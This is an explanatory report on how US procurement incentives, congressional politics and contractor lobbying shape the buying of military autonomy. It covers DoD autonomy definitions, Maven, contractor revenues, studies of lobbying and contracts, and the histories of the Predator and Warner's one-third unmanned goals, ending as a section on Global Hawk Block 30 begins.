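# How procurement incentives and contractor lobbying shape the adoption of military AI autonomy

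## What is military autonomy, and how does the United States buy it?

Military autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a function without a person directing it at that moment. The function may be flying to a point on a map, keeping a camera on a moving truck, or choosing what to shoot at. Some weapons have had such abilities for decades. Advances in AI and the mass use of drones in Ukraine since Russia's 2022 invasion have made armed forces want many more autonomous systems.

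The United States has the fullest public record of how a country buys autonomy. The buyer is the Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its budget reached $1 trillion for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Besides equipping soldiers, this spending brings revenue to firms, factories to the districts of members of Congress, and programmes for officials to run. A rise in spending on autonomy therefore doesn't, by itself, show that forces needed it.

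### Three products under one name

It is more useful to ask which functions a drone performs alone than whether it is autonomous, because the same drone may steer itself home and leave every shot to a soldier at a screen. Sellers and budget documents use "autonomous" for at least three products that differ in which functions they perform alone.

The most familiar uncrewed weapon is the remotely piloted drone. A pilot elsewhere steers it over a radio or satellite link, watches the video and decides when to fire. Software may keep the aircraft level, but the pilot can no longer aim if the link breaks.

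Other weapons select and engage targets themselves, and such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, cites the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and the Patriot air defence system. Under set conditions, both can fire without a person approving each shot. They follow rules that engineers wrote and mostly watch for missiles and aircraft in empty sky. Newer weapons use machine learning software, which learns patterns from example images. This lets them target vehicles and people on cluttered ground, but makes errors harder to predict when the ground looks different from the examples.

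A modest version of this is already on sale in Ukraine. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" modules that keep a drone on its target after Russian jamming has cut the link to the pilot. A person directs the drone until the final stretch of the flight, when the module takes over.

The last product is software that proposes targets to people, and the leading American example is Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 as a pilot with Google, Palantir and other technology companies, to build software that could pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. It is now a programme of record, meaning it has its own continuing line in the defence budget. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines the military's many data sources on one screen and offers AI tools for analysing them. Army units use it to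 view the battlefield and choose potential targets. Toh and Ayoub put planned spending on the system at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times the original 2024 budget.

With Maven, people decide what to strike, and an ordinary crewed aircraft may drop the bomb, but the software still affects who gets hit. Wood and colleagues worry that people who receive a ranked list of targets will accept it too readily, which is a different danger from a drone losing its link and hitting the wrong truck. Evidence that one of these products works, or that soldiers want it, doesn't show the same for the others.

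### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". This includes weapons that the Pentagon calls operator-supervised, which can attack without the operator's approval while an operator watches and can stop them.

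A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and ranking potential targets, timing the shot and guiding the weapon. Homing missiles belong in this class, and Human Rights Watch (2023) also places remotely operated armed drones there. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the official categories to more popular terms. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one has the human "out of the loop". American policy bans none of these, but most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials that semi-autonomous ones do not.

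So the line depends on who selects the target, and the meaning of "select" is open to argument. Under the Department of Defense definition, an operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but may not select a model of tank and let the weapon look for examples. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original order allows the swarm to hunt them one by one.

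A weapon's classification depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, a drone and software maker founded in 2017, sells the Altius, which can find and track targets and could plausibly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. Just Security concludes that forces use the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could be an autonomous one. Buyers of the Altius have thus paid for a capability that policy doesn't let them use, and a later policy change could let them use it without buying a new aircraft.

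The directive's wording and scope are under review. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The 2023 text covers only weapon systems, which on a plain reading excludes software like Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

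Loose use of the word "autonomy" matters most when people measure spending. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". Toh and Ayoub point out that this sum includes remotely operated drones and weapons and leaves out much of the cost of putting AI into other equipment. An army could buy a hundred thousand drones with a pilot for each and gain no machines that choose targets, while a software update to an existing fleet could add that ability and barely show in the budget.

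### The sellers

Most American defence money still goes to the prime contractors, the large established firms that hold the major contracts. The five biggest are Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. New entrants are younger firms, usually with venture capital behind them, and the two best known are Anduril and Palantir, which sells data analysis software. From procurement records, Toh and Ayoub calculated what each earned from defence in fiscal 2025:

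| Supplier | Type | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Prime contractor | $76 billion |
| RTX | Prime contractor | $35 billion |
| Anduril | New entrant | $912 million |
| Palantir | New entrant | $903 million |

Lockheed Martin alone took in more than forty times as much as Anduril and Palantir together. The newcomers stand out for their growth. Anduril's defence revenue was only $27 million in 2019, and investors expect both firms to grow much more. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, above four of the five big primes, and a funding round that year valued Anduril at $60 billion. These valuations make sense only if sales keep rising steeply, which gives both firms a strong interest in the Pentagon's demand for AI and autonomy.

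Established contractors sell autonomy too. Lockheed Martin, for example, makes a long-range anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel from a group. The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also joined the market. All four won Pentagon contracts in 2025 to develop military uses of their models.

Headlines about such deals often quote the ceiling, the most a contract may pay. The obligation, the money the government has committed, can be far smaller. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir combined 75 existing contracts and has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years.

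### From a need to a weapon in the field

Countries differ in how they buy arms, but Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), find six phases that most of them share:

1. The military assesses its operational requirements: what must it be able to do that it can't do now?
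2. Specialists turn the answer into technical requirements, such as range or accuracy.
3. Officials look at possible suppliers and invite bids.
4. They evaluate the bids, negotiate and select a winner.
5. They manage the contract and the deliveries.
6. They review the result.

This sequence of phases suits hardware, but it can be very slow. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Palantir and Anduril have told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months. They have an interest in saying so, but the sequence does fit AI poorly, because developers keep retraining and changing a product after delivery. The phases then tend to overlap and repeat, and a test result may apply to a version that soldiers no longer use.

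In the United States, Congress controls the funding, which adds several more decisions to a purchase. Suppose, for example, that an Army brigade keeps losing small attack drones because jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometre before the target.

An operational need is a gap in what forces can do, stated by those who must fight, that a purchase should fill. The brigade needs to hit vehicles despite jamming, and autonomy is only one way to do that. Software that holds the target after the link drops would work, but a better radio or a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable might too. Under the Department of Defense directive, the commanders who would run a war identify needs that autonomous weapons might meet and pass them up through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

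Army staff officers write the requirement, which states what the drone must do. They will get a semi-autonomous weapon if they ask for a drone that finishes an attack on a target the operator has already picked, and an autonomous one if they ask for a drone that looks for targets itself. Officers benefit when their superiors endorse the requirement, so they have a reason to ask for whatever the leadership currently favours. Changes in enemy jammers may make the requirement obsolete, but by then the officer who wrote it has usually moved to another post.

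**The budget request.** Army budget staff weigh the drone against everything else the service wants, the Secretary of Defense's office settles disputes, and the president sends Congress a request. Planning starts roughly two years before the money arrives. A general who backs the drone has to take funds from tanks or helicopters, which already have defenders in the Pentagon. Support from senior leaders can outweigh that opposition, although the drone's sponsor may change during the process. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were still setting it up in December.

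**Authorisation.** The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the yearly defence policy act. They approve programmes, recommend funding levels and set rules, but they don't supply the money. Recent acts require the Pentagon to report each year on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. In 2026 the Senate committee approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but it was not certain that the full Congress would pass them. A member who works on such rules gains influence over policy but risks blame for holding the troops back, or for allowing a weapon that is later involved in an accident.

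**Appropriation.** The appropriations committees provide the money in a separate bill. They can give the drone less than the Pentagon asked for, or more, or nothing, and an authorised programme without an appropriation has no money to spend. Jobs at home are a member's clearest gain at this stage. The prime contractors have long spread their factories across many congressional districts, and Toh and Ayoub note that Anduril, a Californian company, has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia. Cutting a weapon that constituents build hurts a member politically, regardless of what the brigade thinks of the weapon.

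A programme manager runs the purchase, and a contracting officer with the legal power to bind the government signs the contract. The manager looks good when drones arrive on time. The contracting officer gets little credit for making a bold choice but a lot of trouble if it is faulty, because a losing bidder can file a protest and stall the work for months. A quicker route is an "other transaction agreement", a form of contract for prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules.

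**Testing.** Engineers check that the drone meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers then use it under realistic conditions, while someone jams its communications link. The Army runs most of this itself, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the largest programmes and any others designated for oversight. Testers who report a serious fault antagonise the company, programme office and members of Congress who by now are counting on the drone. If they miss a fault, they may never learn of it, or may learn of it only after soldiers are hurt or killed.

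**Fielding.** The brigade receives its drones. Under the Department of Defense definition, a weapon counts as fielded once units have it for operational use, even if it came from a prototype project. The soldiers bear the physical risk if the software loses the target or picks the wrong one. They are also best placed to judge whether the drone fills the gap they reported, but they have had the least say in the purchase since reporting it.

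## How can one tell whether a purchase follows military need or other incentives?

The Army might buy a drone that can finish its attack despite jamming because a brigade asked for it, a factory was running out of work, a senator wanted jobs at home, or the maker had good lobbyists. The contract won't show which of these reasons mattered. Scholars have argued over these explanations since the Cold War, mostly about bombers and missiles. Their work is useful here because each explanation implies different times for buying to start and stop.

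### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that armed forces buy weapons to deal with enemies. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, explains the permanent American arms industry this way, arguing that the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 made one more or less unavoidable. In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, Johansen and Kruck (2025) make a related argument, that technological change and geopolitical competition explain better than domestic politics why the US government has kept changing how it controls the private firms that develop autonomous weapons. But this does not explain how many weapons the government buys or why.

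Even a weapon that soldiers badly want can arrive late and over budget, so delays and overruns don't prove that a purchase lacked military need. Smith's *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* gives economic reasons why major weapons tend to be late, overpriced and short of their requirements. Development is expensive, the technology is new, the threat keeps changing, and the firms have considerable market power.

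A second explanation is industrial survival. The political scientist James Kurth (1972) called it the "follow-on imperative" in *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement*. Kurth noticed that when a big aerospace production line was about to finish an order, the government tended to give it a new one, usually for a similar product. Lockheed's missile business went from Polaris to Poseidon, for example, and its Georgia plant went from the C-141 transport plane to the larger C-5. On this view, the government buys partly to keep a factory and its skilled workers together. This incentive should slow the adoption of autonomy while the main production lines make crewed aircraft, and speed it up once drone makers have large factories.

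Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, added a "bail-out imperative" for weapons makers in trouble and tested the rival explanations against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The industrial explanation helped explain many of them but did badly on MIRV, a missile that carries several warheads, each with its own target. Strategy and bureaucratic interests, such as a service's attachment to its traditional role, seemed to explain MIRV better. Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough.

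Local jobs, and the votes that come with them, are another incentive. Rebecca Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* (2014) begins with the Second World War, when the government spread arms production into places with little other industry. Members of Congress from such places have a reason to support military spending whatever they think about foreign policy. In her account, a permanent arms industry and a president free to use force are by-products of many officials pursuing separate goals, rather than the result of a plot.

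Kenneth Mayer found a weaker effect in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991). Members of Congress work hard to take credit for contracts, but he found that they have little say over which firm wins a major one. He also found that ideology usually explains their votes on big weapons better than local contracts do. The two books conflict less than they appear to, because Thorpe is mainly concerned with support for a large defence budget, and Mayer with particular awards and votes.

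The last explanation is lobbying, which is often part of a theory of the "military-industrial complex". Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War* describes the uniformed military and the arms industry promoting spending that serves their own interests, often regardless of the country's security needs. Their methods include lobbying, campaign donations and the "revolving door", through which officials take jobs with companies they used to deal with.

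| Main driver | Buying should start when | Buying should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | A new threat or technology exposes a gap | The threat passes, or commanders find something better |
| Industrial survival | A production line is about to run out of work | The factory has other orders |
| Jobs and votes | A well-placed member has a plant to protect | The plant closes or the member loses influence |
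| Lobbying | An influential firm has something to sell | A rival becomes more influential |

### The decline of Curtiss-Wright

Eugene Gholz, another political scientist, tested the theory of the military-industrial complex on Curtiss-Wright, which made aircraft, engines and propellers during the Second World War. Only General Motors won more war contracts by value. If size and connections keep contracts coming, Curtiss-Wright should have thrived in the Cold War.

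In 1948 the Air Force cancelled its order for Curtiss-Wright's XF-87 jet fighter and chose a Northrop design, and Curtiss-Wright closed its aeroplane division. The company still sold many piston engines during the Korean War, but it fell behind General Electric and Pratt & Whitney in jets and was a minor supplier by the 1960s. Gholz, writing in the *Journal of Cold War Studies* in 2000, took this as a challenge to the theory of the military-industrial complex, because political influence couldn't save a firm whose products the services no longer wanted.

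Curtiss-Wright's decline is good evidence against the strong claim that big contractors are safe. Lack of money can't explain the decline of its engine business, since American defence spending more than tripled during the Korean War. The case is weaker evidence against Kurth's argument, which was about production lines rather than companies. North American Aviation took over Curtiss-Wright's plant in Columbus, Ohio, in 1950 and built Navy jets there, so the factory kept making military aircraft despite Curtiss-Wright's decline.

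According to a well-known story, Pentagon officials told arms executives over dinner after the Cold War that the budget could no longer sustain all their companies. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) retells this story and partly disputes it. By the end of the 1990s, mergers had left five large contractors. Firms that controlled the Pentagon probably wouldn't have accepted this, though each survivor may have ended up with more influence.

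Northrop's victory over Curtiss-Wright, the case Gholz studies, shows that the Air Force could reject a powerful supplier, but it leaves open the larger question of whether the Air Force needed a new fighter, and if so, how many.

### Why money and contracts move together

American firms must disclose their lobbying, and the government publishes most of its contracts, so the two are easy to compare. *Top Federal Contractors Spend Millions on Influence, Get Billions in Contracts*, by the watchdog group POGO, compared them for the 100 largest federal contractors of fiscal 2016. Together these firms spent $218 million on lobbying and nearly $71 million on campaign donations, and won more than $262 billion in contracts. The median firm received $1,323 in contracts for each dollar it spent on influence.

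A firm's contracts can't simply be counted as a return on its lobbying. Lockheed Martin would win large contracts without any lobbyists, because it makes aircraft that nobody else can supply. A deeper problem is that firms lobby hardest for what the military already favours. Suppose Army leaders privately decide that they want jam-resistant drones. Five makers hear of this and hire lobbyists, and a year later one of them has a contract. A researcher comparing the records will find that the lobbying preceded the contract, but would find the same thing if the Army had taken no interest in such drones until the lobbyists arrived.

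Firms adjust their lobbying to the money available. Ağca, Igan and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More for Less*, studied the automatic federal spending cuts of March 2013, which hit some budget accounts and spared others under a fixed formula. They matched 138 contractors and compared lobbying in the last three months of 2012 with lobbying in April to June 2013. Firms highly exposed to the cuts raised their lobbying by about 1%, while firms with little exposure reduced theirs by about 12%, though the gap faded within months.

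Firms may also lobby harder when their business is in danger, which biases a simple comparison the other way. If they lobby mostly for threatened programmes, and many of those are cancelled anyway, lobbying will look useless even if it saved a few.

Among the highly exposed firms, those that increased their lobbying more also won more contracts afterwards. Ağca and colleagues think the firms were at least partly seeking preferential treatment, but can't rule out that lobbyists gave officials useful information. An officer who buys an autonomous drone after first hearing about it from a lobbyist has still made a good purchase if the drone works and the brigade needs it.

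### Do connections win contracts?

One way round the problem is to study an event that changed budgets or connections for reasons unrelated to the firms' products. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan (2023) used the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan, which suddenly raised defence spending. They found that firms that lobbied received defence contracts around a third larger than those of firms that did not, with similar evidence for firms that gave to election campaigns or had well-connected directors.

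Ağca and Igan's 2015 draft of *The Lion's Share* sets out a method for separating military need from other incentives. It covers corporations with federal contracts of at least $200,000 in fiscal years 2001 to 2003. Only 4% of the defence suppliers lobbied. The draft compares each firm with its own earlier record, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as Lockheed Martin's size. It also examines contracts from civilian departments, such as Agriculture, which the September 11 attacks should not have affected. Lobbying firms did not gain in those contracts as they did in defence contracts.

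This method can't control for differences in how firms respond to a surge. Firms with lobbyists might also have had spare factory space, or might have made what a war in Afghanistan required. Ağca and Igan checked for this in the published article and found that the gains went mainly to firms with limited ability to support the war effort efficiently, and appeared mainly when contracts received less scrutiny. This suggests that connections mattered more than merit, although they state that the data can't identify a causal link.

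The 2015 draft claimed a causal link, put the advantage of firms that lobbied at 92% rather than a third, and found no robust effect from campaign money. Because the same two researchers got such different figures from the same event, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

*Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) came nearer to an experiment by using close elections. It compared firms that had donated to narrow winners with firms that had donated to narrow losers. Both groups had chosen to donate, and luck largely decided whose candidate took office. The data covered 931 firms and 82,771 federal contracts from 2001 to 2010. Having one more narrow winner than narrow losers among its candidates made a firm 2.0% more likely to receive a contract. Such firms were also more likely to win contracts without competition and to be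 monitored less closely.

The effects were roughly three to seven times larger when the politician sat on a committee relevant to contracts, as one would expect if political influence played a part. They were about the same when the firm had no operations in the politician's district or state, so local jobs can't fully explain them.

The later article, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021), used the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians instead. It found that connected firms bid low and then renegotiate the contract's amount, deadline and incentives. A contracting officer could therefore choose a connected firm in good faith for its low price, then lose the saving in renegotiation.

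Both papers by Brogaard and colleagues cover federal contracts in general, and defence may differ. The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard site that summarises research for reporters, describes a study of 367 firms between 1979 and 2006 that found no evidence of overly politicised defence contracting. Each additional $201,220 in campaign contributions was associated with 107 more contracts, worth about $5.3 million in total. These contracts averaged roughly $50,000 each, far less than a weapons programme costs. Firms' past dealings with the government mattered more than their donations.

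In a draft paper, Ağca and Igan cite work by Cohen, Coval and Malloy, who found that when senators rose to powerful committee positions, firms in their home states increased their sales to the government by more than 20%. The effect came mainly from the Armed Services Committee. This is hard to reconcile with Mayer's view that members have little say over awards, although sales to the government include much more than major weapons.

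Together, these studies make it likely that connections help firms win business, often on easier terms. But they all measure which firms got the money. A well-connected drone maker may beat a rival to an order that the Army would have placed anyway, in which case influence changes the supplier without adding any autonomy. Finding out whether influence made the military buy a kind of weapon it didn't want requires looking at individual programmes.

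### Four checks for a single programme

*Did users ask for the system before anyone offered it?* If need drives a purchase, a unit should have made a dated request that describes the gap rather than a particular company's product. Such a request is strong evidence of need, but its absence proves less, because soldiers can't request a system they don't know about.

Buying that continues after the service has asked to stop is the hardest pattern to explain by military need, and it is what one would expect if a factory or a member of Congress's seat were at stake. Still, a service can misjudge its needs, especially when a new machine threatens the jobs in which its senior officers built their careers. It may also leave something out of its budget request because it expects Congress to fund it anyway.

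One way to tell is to check whether the system did better in tests than the alternatives, or cost less. For the brigade's drone, the alternatives were a better radio and a fibre-optic cable. If a system loses that comparison and is bought anyway, something other than military need must explain the purchase. If it wins, the motive is still uncertain, because officials can buy an effective weapon in response to other incentives.

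*Would the government have bought it without the political push?* This is the only question directly about cause, and nobody can look up the answer. But one can compare the Pentagon's request with what Congress provided, or look at what other countries bought when they faced the same threat without the same lobby. The most likely answer is often that the government would still have bought the system, but in smaller numbers, later, or from another firm.

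The F-35 fighter's second engine shows how these checks can conflict. Pratt & Whitney made the aircraft's main engine, while General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing a rival to compete with it for orders. The Pentagon tried to cancel the rival engine starting with its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it until 2011. Ağca and Igan's draft cites accounts that all three companies lobbied far harder after the Pentagon called the second engine unnecessary.

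Buying continued against the Pentagon's wishes, but that alone doesn't show that politics drove the purchase, because it was unclear whether a second engine would save money. Supporters expected decades of competition to lower prices, as they believed it had for the F-16's engines in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, thought the savings might cover the cost of developing the second engine, but the Pentagon disagreed. The rival engine never entered service, so neither view was tested. The cancellation also involved political pressure, because Pratt & Whitney had been lobbying to remain the only supplier.

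## What does the history of American drone buying show?

American drones make better test cases than the F-35's second engine, which never entered service. The armed forces have flown them in several wars since the 1990s, and reporters, auditors and historians have recorded who wanted them and who didn't. The Predator, the Global Hawk and the Reaper are especially useful cases, as is a law from 2000 in which Congress set targets for how much of the force should be unmanned.

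### The Predator

The Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that a crew on the ground flies by satellite link. Its maker, General Atomics, is a private San Diego company that the brothers Neal and Linden Blue bought in 1986. It began developing drones before it had any Pentagon contracts. The Predator's design descends from Amber, a drone by the Israeli designer Abraham Karem, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had sponsored without success.

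The request for the Predator came from the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted constant surveillance of the Balkans instead of occasional pictures. Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* (2010), a history from a think tank tied to the Air Force Association, dates the request to the winter of 1992, when the former Yugoslavia was in turmoil. The Pentagon's specification called for a drone that could fly 500 nautical miles and stay over the area for 24 hours. One would expect a dated request like this, describing a gap, if need drives a purchase. But the services that would have to pay for the aircraft didn't want it. The Army and Navy gave it nominal support, the Air Force contributed one pilot, and Congress ended up funding the project directly.

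The first Predator flew in July 1994, and a year later Predators were flying over Bosnia. The Air Force and Navy had declined to run the operation, so an Army-led unit flew the aircraft from Albania. The unit pulled out in November 1995, after losing two aircraft and having trouble with ice on the wings. According to a later Pentagon study, icing kept the Predator from flying almost 60% of its missions there. Despite these problems, commanders in the Balkans wanted more of its video.

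The Air Force then changed its mind. Its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, saw that the Predator would survive and thought that the Army, which was crashing another drone at an alarming rate, would ruin it. He set up a Predator squadron before the Air Force won control of the aircraft in April 1996.

Ehrhard looked for cases of pilots obstructing drones and found none of any consequence, although the earlier reluctance is often blamed on pilots' dislike of machines that might replace them. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, does describe many Air Force pilots as disdaining drones, but Ehrhard points out that in 1972 the Air Force was directing 14 of the 16 major American drone programmes. A think tank close to the Air Force has reason to prefer Ehrhard's account, but Fogleman was a fighter pilot himself. Rivalry with the Army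 seems to have done more for the Predator than any test result.

Members of Congress also claimed some of the credit. An earmark is money or equipment for a named project that Congress adds to the defence budget beyond what the Pentagon asked for. Representative Jerry Lewis, a California Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, claimed more than $100 million in earmarks for the Predator alone, according to *Drones create a buzz in Southern California aerospace industry*, a *Los Angeles Times* article. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also claimed earmarks had advanced the aircraft by "two, three years", in time for Bosnia. Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, replied that the Predator was an established programme, so Congress was only deciding how much money it got.

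Flake's objection holds for the late 1990s, when the Predator had a place in the Air Force's own budget, but not for the program's early years. Ehrhard concludes that the services would never have built the aircraft if the choice had been up to them. Thomas Cassidy, who ran General Atomics' aircraft business, made a similar point about Congress's early support.

Lewis's claim still proves less than it seems to. A Predator that arrived three years late would have missed Bosnia but would have been flying well before the war in Afghanistan began in 2001. The bigger risk was that the Air Force might never have taken an interest in the drone without Bosnia.

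General Atomics worked hard to keep its support in Congress. In 2006 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative journalism organisation, and two partners analysed travel disclosure records and found that the company had paid roughly $660,000 for 86 congressional trips between 2000 and mid-2005. Northrop Grumman and Boeing, both far larger, had together spent about $25,000. Nearly all the travellers were aides, mostly to members of committees that mattered to the company. In March 2005 eight of them flew to Australia and, by Cassidy's account, sat in on meetings with defence officials there. One aide said, "We did not push the Predator." Cassidy said the meetings were meant to sell Australia the Predator B, a larger model now better known as the Reaper.

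Henn reported in *Power Trips, Part 2*, a radio investigation from the same project, that the trips were legal. Two months after the spring 2005 trips, the House quadrupled the Air Force's purchase of Predator Bs, at a cost of more than $210 million. But the Air Force had already announced its own plan in March 2005 to spend more than $5 billion on Predators. The trips also can't explain the aircraft's origins, because the Predator had been flying for about six years before the earliest of them. At most, the trips enlarged or hastened an order for aircraft the Air Force already wanted.

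The Predator did poorly in tests. In a 2001 report, the Pentagon's testing office listed "numerous shortcomings", including poor target location, ineffective communications and trouble with weather as mild as rain. Predators made up a small fraction of the Air Force's fleet but had almost 10% of its major crashes between October 1999 and June 2005. On 6 September 2001, at an airport in the Mojave Desert, Cassidy tried to interest firefighting officials in using the aircraft to spot wildfires, but none of them bought one.

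The attacks on New York and Washington came five days later, and Cassidy's phone "started ringing off the hook". The Air Force had begun arming the Predator in 2000 under General John Jumper. A paper summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine credits that project to the service alone. The United States started the war in Afghanistan with two armed drones. A 2001 Pentagon report predicted 290 drones by 2010, and the actual number was nearly 8,000, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. That total includes many small, unarmed models, but the timing fits military need much better than lobbying, since General Atomics had been courting Congress for years before the war brought the surge.

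The Air Force never asked to stop buying the Predator in these years, which would have been the usual sign that politics was driving the purchase. The early funding was odd, though, because Congress paid for an aircraft that no service would sponsor. Without that money, the United States would almost certainly still have bought drones for Afghanistan and Iraq, but it might not have had a working one in the first weeks of fighting.

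### The one-third goals

While Cassidy was still looking for customers, John Warner of Virginia, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, initially proposed that the military replace a third of its tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles with unmanned systems within ten years, Inside Defense reported.

The proposal had shrunk by the time it became law. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that one third of operational deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010, and one third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. The section's definitions greatly narrowed both goals. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working enemy air defences. Thirty drones would be a third of a fleet with sixty crewed aircraft, so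 the goal concerned only dozens of aircraft. The ground goal covered only vehicles that the Army bought through its Future Combat System programme. Remotely controlled machines counted as unmanned, so the forces could have met both goals without any autonomy.

Warner didn't base the idea on a request from any unit. In *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), a National Journal article run by Government Executive, he said that after a war in Kosovo without American combat deaths, the country would never again accept heavy casualties. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald attribute much of American drone buying to beliefs of this kind. Warner also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits. He admitted that the deadlines were a challenge and compared the plan to firing a shotgun into the sky to get attention.

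The Army's chief weapons buyer, Paul Hoeper, called it "a great idea", because the Army wanted to become lighter and a vehicle without a crew needs less armour. Air Force leaders said they would welcome unmanned aircraft that could spare a pilot's life. Warner's allies assured pilots they would always have a place in the air.

Warner also asked Kent Kresa, Northrop Grumman's chief executive, whether the goals were technically feasible. Kresa gave his "unqualified support", and Warner had an article by him printed in the Congressional Record (2000). Kresa's advice wasn't disinterested, since Northrop Grumman stood to sell the aircraft, but Warner had approached the company. Boeing's chief executive, Philip Condit, was less encouraging, even though Boeing was developing an unmanned combat aircraft. He thought the technology would be fairly easy but funding it would be hard, because payments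 for three new crewed fighters were coming due.

Kresa's article does contain some evidence of military demand. Two regional commanders, Generals Wesley Clark and Anthony Zinni, had told Warner's committee that they needed more drones. But they wanted them for surveillance around the clock and in bad weather, while Warner's goals were for bombers and ground combat vehicles.

Little came of the air goal. In its 2005 defence review, the Pentagon restructured its joint programme for unmanned combat aircraft and called for a long-range aircraft that could fly from carriers, according to a White House programme assessment. That work led to the Navy's experimental X-47B. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) discussed the 2010 goal in light of the joint programme's "demise". Warner's committee had meanwhile become more ambitious, proposing in 2006 that anyone developing a new crewed system should first have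 to certify that an unmanned one couldn't do the job. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) reported this proposal and added that nobody had expected the forces to meet the original goals.

The Pentagon cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, which left almost no unmanned ground vehicles to count toward the goal. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later said that the Army would fall well short of one third because the goal had proved too expensive and technically difficult. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* also reports her view that unmanned ground vehicles were useful for certain jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs. Condit was right about the money but too optimistic about the technology, at least for ground vehicles.

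The ground goal did help produce a famous race. In 2003 DARPA decided to offer a prize for autonomous ground vehicles, and it later told Congress that the prize supported the 2015 goal (DARPA, 2006). Fifteen vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and the best covered about 7 of the 142 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's entry finished in just under seven hours and won the $2 million prize. The vehicles had to drive without any human control, which is harder than the remote control that the law would have accepted.

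DARPA (2014) credits the first race with setting off major advances in autonomous ground vehicles, though the agency was judging its own work. The 2006 report also gives other reasons for the prize, including a National Academy of Engineering study of prize competitions. Even so, the prize is the clearest case here of a political goal promoting autonomy itself, and it worked through research rather than a purchase.

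Two of the four checks don't apply to the goals, because the Air Force had no production line to close and no finished weapon to compare with a crewed one. Without Warner, the forces would probably have bought the same aircraft, though existing research would have received less money and attention, since the act refers to an Air Force programme for unmanned combat aircraft that was already under way. By about 2012, according to the House Intelligence Committee, the United States had more than 7,500 unmanned aircraft, which made up a third of all its military aircraft. That was the fraction Warner had wanted, but it was the result of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and consisted of surveillance drones rather than stealthy bombers.

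### Global Hawk Block 30

The section of the act after Warner's goals ordered a demonstration of the Global Hawk, a jet drone that Northrop Grumman assembles in Palmdale, California. It collects images and signals from high altitude and can stay up for more than a day. In 2013 the Center for Public Integrity investigated how one version, the Block 30, had survived the Air Force's attempt to get rid of it.

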